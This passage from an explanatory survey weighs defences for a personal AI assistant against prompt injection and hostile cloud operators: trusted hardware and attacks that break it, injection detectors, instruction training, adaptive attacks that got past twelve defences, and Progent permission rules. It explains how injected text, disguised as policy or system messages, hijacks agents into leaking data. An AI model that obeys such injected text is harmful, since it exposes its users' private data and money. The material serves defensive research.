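Forough and colleagues distinguish four kinds of adversary, which they rank from weakest to strongest. Hardware isolation is most useful against the infrastructure operator and least useful against the outside attacker, the weakest of the four.

| Adversary | Example for Alice | What a TEE does | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker, with no privileged access | A stranger who sends her an email | Keeps the assistant's memory closed to direct access | Hijacking the assistant with text |
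| Co-tenant on the same server | Another customer of the cloud company | Blocks direct reading of her data | Inferring data from timing, shared caches or traces left in a GPU |
| Infrastructure operator | An employee or intruder who controls the hypervisor | Blocks reading and alteration of protected memory, and lets her check the code | Stopping the service, restoring old data, watching traffic |
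| Compromised agent | A plumbing firm's booking agent that has turned hostile | Identifies the program and secures the connection to it | False or hostile messages from a correctly identified program |

The threat from co-tenants is real. Forough and colleagues describe LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that let one customer reconstruct another's conversations with a language model from data left in shared GPU memory. TEEs make such leaks harder but don't rule them out.

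The operator also keeps some power over a protected agent. Encryption hides the content of a request, but the timing and size of the traffic can show which tool the assistant called and how often. An operator who sees Alice's assistant contact a cancer clinic every week has learned something private about her. The operator can also slow the assistant down or switch it off, because TEEs don't guarantee availability.

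### Why a TEE cannot stop prompt injection

The argument has four premises.

1. A TEE limits access to the agent's memory from outside. It doesn't limit what the program inside does with its own data.
2. Injected text comes in through a permitted input. The assistant itself fetches the stranger's email, using the mail tool that Alice gave it.
3. Attestation identifies code. It provides no evidence that the text this code reads is true or well meant.
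4. The stolen data leaves through a permitted output, such as an email or a web request.

If all four premises hold, a hijacked assistant inside a TEE will leak Alice's tax folder just as it would on an ordinary server. Forough and colleagues also conclude that confidential computing cannot prevent the effects of injected text. EchoLeak, for example, used only Copilot's normal inputs and outputs, so running Copilot in a TEE would have made no difference. Each premise is open to objections, though, and some of the objections show that hardware can help a little.

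One objection to the first premise is that developers can put a policy check inside the TEE, as Bodea and colleagues do in their system, Omega. Such a check can block a leak, but its rules would block the same leak on an unprotected machine. The TEE adds protection against the operator removing those rules.

The second premise is true of a stranger but not of a hostile operator, who has other ways to inject text into an agent on an ordinary server. The operator could write a false note into the agent's memory, change its system prompt, or alter the bank's reply before it reaches the model. A TEE blocks direct writes to protected memory. If the assistant's encrypted connections end inside the TEE, the operator can't change a reply in transit either. TEEs therefore prevent some injection by closing the routes that only an operator has, though the operator can still inject text by emailing Alice,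 as anyone can.

A TEE also helps indirectly against prompt injection by hiding the agent's prompts and code from the operator. Abdollahi and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker who has seen even part of these can write better injections. An outsider, however, may still be able to get the model to reveal its system prompt.

One possible objection to the third premise is that inputs could be measured as well as code. This works only when an input's correct form is known in advance, as with the models and prompts that Omega measures. A new email has no correct form to compare it with. A hash can show that nobody changed the email after a certain point, and a signature can show whose account it came from, but the plumber's invoice could pass both checks and still contain a thief's account number.

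Attested tools have the same limitation. A tool server can prove which program it is running before the agent connects, which stops an impostor from posing as Alice's mail service. Forough and colleagues report that tool servers were trivial to impersonate without attestation in Omega's tests. But a genuine mail service is supposed to deliver email from strangers, so it will still deliver the hostile email.

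As for the fourth premise, the assistant could refuse to send private data to any program that hasn't attested itself. A thief's server would usually fail that test. Such a rule might stop many leaks in a company whose agents deal only with a fixed set of internal services. But Alice writes to her accountant and her sister, who read their mail on ordinary computers. A rule strict enough to block the thief would block them too, and once she makes exceptions, the assistant needs some way other than attestation to decide which recipients are safe.

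### Why software checks cannot stop the operator

Conversely, on an ordinary server, even a perfect filter for hostile emails and an error-free reference monitor would not protect Alice's assistant from someone who controls the hypervisor. That person could copy the tax figures out of memory, because reading memory involves no email or tool call. They could also change the monitor's rules, so it would fail Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamperproof.

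Cryptography offers an alternative that doesn't depend on trusted hardware. With fully homomorphic encryption, a server can compute on data without decrypting it. With secure multi-party computation, several servers share the work so that none of them sees all the data. Forough and colleagues estimate that these methods slow computation by a factor of 100 to 10,000, so a reply that now takes two seconds would take between three minutes and more than five hours. TEEs are therefore the practical option for large models.

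### Services that forget and agents that remember

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. When Apple announced the service in June 2024, it required the servers to use personal data only to answer the current request and to retain none of it afterwards, even in logs, which makes the data easier to protect. It also required that Apple's own staff have no access to the data during processing. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it, and outside researchers can inspect that software. Apple built the system on its own chips, but the design still requires attestation before secrets are released.

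A server that keeps no data between requests has no long-term memory to poison and no secrets from earlier requests for a later injection to reach. A hostile document can still distort the answer to the request that contains it.

Alice's assistant can't forget in this way, because she wants it to remember next month what she told it today. Her phone could store the memory and send the relevant notes with each request. The servers would then stay stateless, but a planted note would also be stored on the phone and sent with the requests.

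If the memory stays in the cloud, the assistant has to write it to disk, which is outside the TEE. It can first encrypt the memory with a key that only attested code receives. Every software update changes the code's measurement, so someone must approve each new version before it gets the key.

Rollback is a harder problem. The operator can't read the encrypted notes but can save a copy of them and put it back later. Suppose Alice discovers the planted note about copying invoices and deletes it. If the operator then restores last week's disk, the note returns, and the assistant still passes attestation because its code hasn't changed. To prevent this, the system needs a record that the operator can't reset, showing which version of the notes is the latest.

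Forough and colleagues consider protection for persistent memory much less mature than protection for single model calls. Of the seven systems they compare in detail, only one directly protects the confidentiality of an agent's memory, and four do so in part. None fully guarantees freshness, meaning that data or evidence is current and not an old copy.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

These protections depend on the hardware working as its makers say. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to the server can defeat the isolation cheaply with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module.

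These attacks exploit a compromise in the design of server TEEs. Intel's earlier version for personal computers changed the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. To protect up to a terabyte, chipmakers moved to deterministic encryption and dropped the protections against altered and replayed data, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *Poster: TEE.fail*. The same data at the same address now produces the same ciphertext until the key changes (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and old ciphertext put back at the same address still decrypts correctly.

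| Attack | Made public | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the device does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects memory addresses |
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes |

WireTap and TEE.fail observe memory traffic without altering it. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to TDX and SEV-SNP. When Intel's attestation software signs something, pieces of the secret key determine which entries it looks up in a table. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of the table's entries, identified which ones the software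 used, and so recovered the key from a single signature.

With that key, they could sign false reports that programs were running under TDX protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and ran GPU work unprotected while it appeared secure. If Alice's phone accepted such a report, it would send her secrets at step 5. Locking up her own server wouldn't help, because the stolen key could come from a different machine anywhere.

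Battering RAM and DDRop actively interfere with memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the Battering RAM device behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The design of DDR5 blocks this redirection. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) got round this by making the memory module discard a write without notifying the processor, which then continues with the old data. On TDX, they used this to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory. They also got a rogue virtual machine through attestation by giving it the measurement of a legitimate one.

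Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope for their products. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers. It recommended an optional integrity mode as extra protection against redirected addresses. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. DDRop has since shown that Intel's integrity mode stops the debug attack but not the forged measurement.

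The makers' position is consistent, but it doesn't fit well with how people sell and use TEEs. Chuang and colleagues conclude that "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud", but people usually buy a TEE so that they don't have to. How serious this is for Alice depends on who the prying operator is. A technician with a key to the server room can plug in a circuit board, but a hacker who has broken into the cloud company over the internet can't, so the TEE remains a real obstacle for the hacker. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and access compelled by the authorities.

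Guarded data centres reduce the risk, but an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a related weakness found by a team under Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A client can check a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one, because an attacker can relay the genuine server's evidence. The team tried seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real services, including the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. Some operators of TEE networks have begun to verify a machine's location or accept only listed processors, which Chuang and colleagues recommend.

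### Attacks through software alone

Several attacks published in 2026, mostly on AMD chips, need no interposer. They are more worrying for Alice because a remote intruder might use them. *StackWarp* (2026) broke the integrity of SEV-SNP by changing the value a protected program uses to find its working data. According to Tom's Hardware, the Fabricked attack, which exploits how AMD's chips route memory traffic during start-up, worked every time and could forge attestation reports.

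*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) describes Mior, an attack on the table that records who owns each page of memory. A security processor on the chip fills in this table as the server starts, and the researchers believe it then reads the entries back to check them. They redirected both operations to a graphics card they controlled. The card returned the expected values, so the server started without an error while part of the real table stayed blank. The hypervisor could then rewrite the protections. In all 1,000 attempts, the researchers read and changed the memory of a protected virtual machine. They also made a malicious machine's attestation report describe a harmless one. The attack requires control of the server's start-up firmware as well as its hypervisor, and the researchers tested it on only one processor.

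Skyfall, made public in the same week, only reads data. The hypervisor makes a protected virtual machine fail to start, then recovers fragments of the machine's state left in the processor's cache. The researchers obtained a disk encryption key this way, though they had altered the test machine to pause while the key could be recovered.

AMD treats Mior and Skyfall as flaws to repair. It lists low-level fixes for both from August 2026, and planned to send server makers the complete firmware for Skyfall in November and Mior in December. Until a cloud company installs the updates, its customers remain exposed. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so Alice's phone could refuse to send secrets to a server that is out of date. This check is reliable only if the keys that sign the reports stay secret. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described how to extract the secret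 seed of those keys from AMD's older Milan processors, using software alone.

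## Filtering: detecting or marking injected text

Even on flawless protected hardware, an assistant will read a stranger's email and may act on it. The most obvious software defence is filtering, which covers any method that judges or marks content. A filter can screen an email before the model reads it, label it as outside material, or check the model's output for secrets. Training a model to discount instructions in tool results also counts, because the model then does the judging itself. Filters are easy to add because they need no rules about what Alice's assistant may do. Their weakness is that the attacker writes the text they judge.

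### Detectors that read the input

When the mail search returns the plumber's email, the harness can pass the text to a detector before it reaches the model. The detector scores how much the text resembles an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the harness withholds the email or warns Alice.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three detectors, Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, as built in much the same way. The developers of each took BERT, a small and fairly old language model, and trained it further on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks.

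Other detectors test how the text affects a model. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the suspicious text that follows. If it fails to repeat the word, the text has probably changed the model's behaviour. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent still tries to forward Alice's tax folder, the instruction must have come from the email.

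Detectors that do well on standard benchmarks can still miss many attacks. Attention Tracker, which monitors how much attention a model pays to its original instructions, separated hostile from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test on another benchmark in which it missed 69% of attacks, and all of them once the attacker added some separator tokens. Attackers can also make text hard to notice, for instance by encoding it, hiding it in an image or burying it in a long document. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 27 used hard-to-notice text.

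### False alarms and misses

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose Alice's assistant reads 10,000 documents over a few months, and ten of them are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. (These numbers are invented, though 1% is also the false alarm rate that PromptArmor achieved in MPBench.)

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
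|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Let through | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only nine of the 109 alerts, about 8%, are real. In general, if b is the share of documents that are hostile, d the share of those the detector catches, and f the share of harmless documents it flags, the share of alerts that are real is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f). Here b is one in a thousand, and f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half the alerts to be real.

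Alice could raise the threshold, but then the detector would miss more attacks. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1% and the detection rate to 60%, she would get ten false alarms, and four hostile documents would reach the model. If she keeps the original threshold, she must either lose about a hundred genuine messages, perhaps including an invoice, or check each alert herself. After dozens of false alarms, she may well stop checking carefully.

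The calculation also treats detection as random. A 90% detection rate is an average over some set of attacks, and an attacker who can test emails against the same detector will send only those it fails to flag.

### Marking text and training the model

Spotlighting adds markers that distinguish trusted from untrusted text and tells the model how to treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model reads Alice's request to pay the plumber after it reads the email. Both are easy to add because they change only the context, but they rely on the model not to follow instructions in the untrusted text.

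Developers can instead train the model to rank instructions by source. In an instruction hierarchy, the system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then tool results. Training examples contain conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to follow the higher one. StruQ and MetaSecAlign concentrate on the lowest level. They put hostile instructions into the data part of training examples and train the model to carry on with the original task.

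Training a model to rank instructions by source makes it less likely to obey an email, but the ranking is only a learned tendency. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of this instruction hierarchy on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in which existing attacks, not adapted to the defence, scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 on two benchmarks. One reason may be that models judge who is speaking partly by style, as Ye and colleagues found in their role-tag experiments.

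### Output filters

An output filter checks the model's answer before the harness displays it, or a tool call before the harness runs it. Ordinary code can search for data with a known format, such as card numbers and access tokens, and for links to unfamiliar sites. It works less well for Alice's tax figures, which look like any other numbers, or for a secret that the model has reworded or encoded. Link filters also have to recognise every form a link can take. EchoLeak got past Copilot's filter by writing the link in a less common notation.

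Some output filters use a model as the judge. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which probes inspect tool results for injected instructions and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Like a reference monitor, the classifier checks each call before it runs, but it relies on learned patterns instead of fixed rules, so clever wording may change its decision.

### How attackers adapted to twelve defences

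Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks against each of twelve defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model produce forbidden content.

All the automated attacks used the same loop of proposing hostile text, scoring how well it worked, and using the best versions to propose more. Against most of the injection defences, one language model wrote new versions of the text, the team ran each against the defended agent, and a second model rated the result from 1 to 10. The ratings, the agent's responses and any detector's confidence score went into the next round. For some defences, the team used reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model on its own successes. They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes,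 in which more than 500 people tried to write injections by hand.

| Defence | Form | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Over 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Marking | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Success in every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
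| Data Sentinel | Detector with a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Detector that runs the agent twice | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the design |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the attack success rate against spotlighting and sandwiching had been as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. Attacks on the two jailbreak defences succeeded 96 to 100% of the time. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table doesn't show which is best.

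The successful texts exploited the assumptions behind each defence. Sandwiching emphasises the user's task, so attackers presented their own task as a necessary step towards it. Attackers usually imitated a system message when targeting the trained models. Texts that got past the detectors often read like routine company policy, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also raise many false alarms on genuine office mail. The text used against MELON included a condition that switched the instruction off when the agent was only summarising.

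On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human contestant succeeded every time. Stacking several detectors didn't solve the problem either.

Alice's stranger would have a harder time than Nasr and colleagues did, because someone who sends an email usually gets no reply, let alone a detector's confidence score. The team deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power and knowledge of the system, as is standard in security research, and didn't try to measure how much effort each defence takes to break. Their results show that a determined attacker can get through, but they don't measure how often ordinary attackers will.

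Still, the attacks Alice faces in her inbox may be more like laboratory attacks than they seem. An attacker can buy a subscription to the same assistant and practise on it in private. Attacks also carry over between models. For instance, Anthropic's browser tests use attacks that its researchers developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and some still work on newer models when the extra safeguards are off.

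### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In an example from 2025, Narisetty and colleagues quote Claude Opus 4.5's results in a test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems.

| Attempts | Reported success | Success if attempts were independent |
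|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The reported figures rise more slowly because attempts in the same situation tend to succeed or fail together, as some situations are much easier to exploit than others. If attacks always succeeded in 4.7% of situations and never in the rest, repeating them would gain the attacker nothing. The actual results lie between that extreme and fully independent attempts, with 37% of situations withstanding a hundred attempts.

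That is better than would be expected under independence, but far worse than the 4.7% suggests. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that a defence of this kind reduces the number of incidents without putting a limit on them.

An attack's chance of success depends on the agent's task as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it controlled a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

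### Figures for newer models

Newer models are much better at resisting existing attacks. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan selected the attacks from public contests, choosing ones that worked on several models. The attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the success rate was 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company. Most other models had rates between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's injection probes, while the other companies' services may have had their own safeguards.

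Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an attack tool from Gray Swan that learns. Shade trained on the same 40 coding scenarios it then attacked, with 200 attempts at each. The table shows results for Shade's stronger version against models that reasoned before answering.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
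|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the number of scenarios with at least one breach fell only from 38 to 36. The probes therefore help a great deal against a single attempt but very little against an attacker who can make 200.

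The Fable 5.1 row includes responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a separate safety classifier, meant to catch dangerous hacking requests, diverted about 64% of requests to it. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. Fable 5.1 may therefore resist attacks much better than the row suggests, but an attacker faces the whole product, including any model it falls back on.

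Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, because a real attacker doesn't know the exact deployment and risks detection with every attempt. In its browser tests, which used attacks not trained on the newest models, auto mode reduced the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 2.64% to zero. A zero like this is hard to interpret. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an outside firm's test of Claude Code's auto mode, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each without a successful attack. Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

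Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI scores from October of 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. Alice has to worry about indirect attacks, and if the score is the share of attacks resisted, about one in 35 of them succeeds. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in an earlier model.

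There is less evidence on Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon. The security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with the detector, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one in which any attacks on the model succeeded. *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks and attacks modelled on real ones. The lack of successful attacks on other benchmarks could mean that the model is very robust or that those benchmarks' attacks are outdated.

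### What state adds

A detector usually checks each text separately as it arrives. This suits an agent that keeps no state between tasks, but it is less suited to Alice's assistant, which combines what it read today with what it stored last month.

In the MemPoison tests, notes that were harmful only in combination often got past a check made when they were stored. To catch them, a filter would have to judge each new note together with the old ones. With 1,000 notes in memory, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so checking every combination soon becomes impractical. The harness can instead limit the check to the notes it retrieves for a task, but that check happens only when the assistant is about to use them.

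After a developer updates a detector to catch a new kind of attack, injected text that the agent stored earlier stays in memory unless the harness scans the memory again. Even a new scan may miss the attack if the agent reworded the text when storing it.

Output filters can fail in a similar way when an assistant keeps state. An attacker could make the assistant leak a secret over several messages, each containing too little of it to match the filter's patterns. To catch this, the filter would need a record of what the assistant had already sent, and to whom.

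Memory also makes each injection the filter misses more harmful. Suppose a thief sends Alice one hostile email a week, and each has a 1% chance of planting a false note in the assistant's memory. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success within a year is about 41%. After that, the thief doesn't need to send more emails, because the assistant will keep retrieving the note.

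Injected notes that contain no command are even harder to detect. If a note says that a plumber has a new account number, a filter can't tell from the wording whether that's true.

### Where filters are worth having

Filters are still useful because most attackers are not research teams with unlimited attempts, and many send the same text to everyone. If a thief emails a thousand people's assistants and a filter stops 90% of the attacks, it protects 900 people. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors a limited part of a broader defence, but a useful one because they are easy to deploy and block unsophisticated attacks.

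Filters also use relatively few resources. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that those that work on text were efficient but offered no robust guarantees, while some that control the agent's actions used up to three times as many resources as an undefended agent. MELON is an exception among filters because it runs the agent twice. Filters also don't require anyone to write a policy in advance, which is hard when an assistant's next task might be anything.

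Anthropic checks both incoming text and outgoing actions, which is sensible because an attack has to pass both checks. If each check independently missed 20% of attacks, 4% would get past both. The share would probably be higher against an attacker who tunes one text to defeat both checks, as Nasr and colleagues did with combined defences.

Of Alice's four cases, filters are best suited to the commanded leak. A detector may recognise the instruction in the email, a trained model may ignore it, and an output filter may detect a private file being sent to a stranger. A detector may also catch the planted note if the email orders the assistant to remember something. It is much less likely to do so if the email only states a preference, or once the note is in memory.

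The false account number contains nothing for an injection detector to find. A filter could flag every message that changes someone's bank details, which might prompt Alice to phone the plumber, but the flag wouldn't show which account number is right. Filtering also doesn't help against the prying operator, who sends no text to check.

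## Permissions: limiting what the agent may do

Permissions can protect Alice's tax folder at the point where the assistant tries to send it somewhere. A reference monitor between the model and its tools checks each proposed action against the rules for the task. If those rules don't allow outgoing email, the monitor blocks the message, however the attacker worded the injection.

### Least privilege

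Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, a program should have only the access its job requires. An ordinary program has one job, so an administrator can set its access once. Alice's assistant may pay a bill at nine and answer letters at ten, and access broad enough for both is too broad for either. Several kinds of limit can narrow it:

- Tools. Paying a bill takes a mail search and a bank transfer, so the assistant doesn't need to send email or delete files.
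- Arguments. The transfer tool might accept only amounts up to £300, or only accounts on a list.
- Frequency. One bill needs one transfer. Without a limit on the number, a hijacked assistant could make fifty small ones.
- Duration. Permission to pay the plumber should lapse when the task ends, or a later injection can use it.

Alice or the developer can write a fixed policy in advance. Nothing in an email can change it, but the same rules have to suit every task, so they tend to be too loose for some and too strict for others. A policy derived from Alice's request can be much narrower. Since she makes requests in ordinary language, a language model usually has to draft the policy, and the model may get it wrong. Asking Alice to confirm each action requires no policy but takes up her attention.

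### How Progent works

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, combined fixed rules, rules drafted for the task and user approval in one system. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule either allows or forbids calls to a certain tool, under conditions on the tool's arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, look up a value in a list or match a text pattern. A rule also has a fallback for blocked calls, which can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the model can try something else. A policy for paying the plumber might contain these rules:

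| Effect | Tool | Condition | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid | Bank transfer | The account is not on Alice's list of payees | Ask Alice |
| Allow | Mail search | The search text contains "plumber" | Error message |
| Allow | Bank transfer | The amount is at most £300 | Error message |

When the model produces a tool call, ordinary code checks it as follows:

1. It picks out the rules for that tool and puts any "forbid" rules first.
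2. It tests each rule's condition against the actual arguments. The first rule whose condition holds decides the matter.
3. If no condition holds, it blocks the call and, by default, returns an error message.

If a stranger's email makes the model try to email the tax folder to someone, the code blocks the call because no rule mentions outgoing email. If the model tries to transfer £240 to an unknown account, the "forbid" rule applies and Alice gets a question. But the conditions cover only one call at a time, so a rule that allows one £300 transfer also allows ten.

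A language model drafts the task's rules from Alice's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. Alice or the developer can add fixed rules, which take priority over the drafted ones. But it may not be clear from the request which tools the task needs. If Alice asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list in her mailbox, the model can't determine what to allow until the agent has opened the list. Progent therefore lets the model revise its rules as the agent works. The model first decides, without seeing a tool's result, whether the result could affect which rules are needed. If so, it reads the result and drafts new rules.

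The result may contain an injection, so Progent checks the new rules before applying them. It uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all be true at once, to determine whether the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed. If so, the update is a narrowing and takes effect immediately, as when the limit on Alice's transfer falls from £300 to £240. If the new policy allows even one new call, the update is an expansion and needs approval. Replacing one permitted account with another counts as an expansion, even though the number of permitted accounts stays the same.

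### Does Progent hold up?

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

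In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver's check blocked nothing, so the low rates came from the rules that the model drafted. The initial policy without updates reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. The rate was zero with a person reviewing the initial policy and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed that this person would never approve a malicious address. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had fairly little to do.

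*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that a hostile tool result might lead the update mechanism to loosen those policies. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks designed to exploit updates, again with automatic approval, and these raised the success rate only slightly.

Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe Research repeated the test in June 2026 with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and policy writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and ran everything three times. They also wrote an adaptive attack that presented the malicious action as a necessary, already authorised step, to try to get the policy model to allow it.

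| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent with adaptive attack | User tasks completed under attack, no defence | User tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

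The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, possibly because the disguise meant to fool the policy model also made the agent less likely to follow the instruction. Narisetty and colleagues accept that the result may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. They tried only one hand-made attack on one small model, and didn't test an optimised attack or one that used only permitted tools. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the workspace environment, where no attack succeeded even without a defence, Progent halved the number of completed tasks.

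*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger test. A language model gets six rounds per target to rewrite the injected text, using only each version's success rate as feedback. The table shows the results for agents based on GPT-4o-mini. The attacks took place in three of AgentDojo's environments, and the last column comes from AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks.

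| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% | 25.0% |
| DataFilter | Model that removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% | 41.7% |
| Progent | Rules for each task | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | Planned tool calls, checked by a model | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
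| ROPE | Tracks where arguments come from | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| CaMeL | Fixed program with tracked data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% | Not tested |

(The adaptive rate can be lower than the fixed one because the attacker had to submit newly written text, even where the old text worked better.)

Adapting the attacks made them much more successful against the filters but hardly more successful against Progent. Across the five models that Ma and colleagues tested, adaptive attacks on Progent succeeded 0.5 to 7.7% of the time, and Progent reduced utility on AgentDojo by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points. A determined attacker might do somewhat better, because Ma and colleagues saved money by developing the attacks against a different policy model from the one used in the final test.

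On AgentDyn, however, Progent greatly reduced the share of tasks the agent completed. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built this benchmark because only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require an agent to change its plan as it goes. All 60 of AgentDyn's tasks do. They take seven steps on average, give the agent 27 to 39 tools to choose from, and involve following a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 37.80% to 1.69%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53.33% to 6.67%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share fell from 51.67% to 25%.

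Li and colleagues found that the policy model has trouble assigning the right permissions when there are many tools, and that its mistakes build up over a long task until Progent blocks nearly everything useful. GPT-4o completed 8.33% of the tasks with Tool Filter, which picks the permitted tools once at the start, and none with CaMeL. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in their own tests, where some defences looked effective on standard benchmarks only because they suppressed information that a real task would need. Progent's low attack rates are therefore most informative about short, predictable jobs such as paying a bill.

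### Rules about combinations of powers

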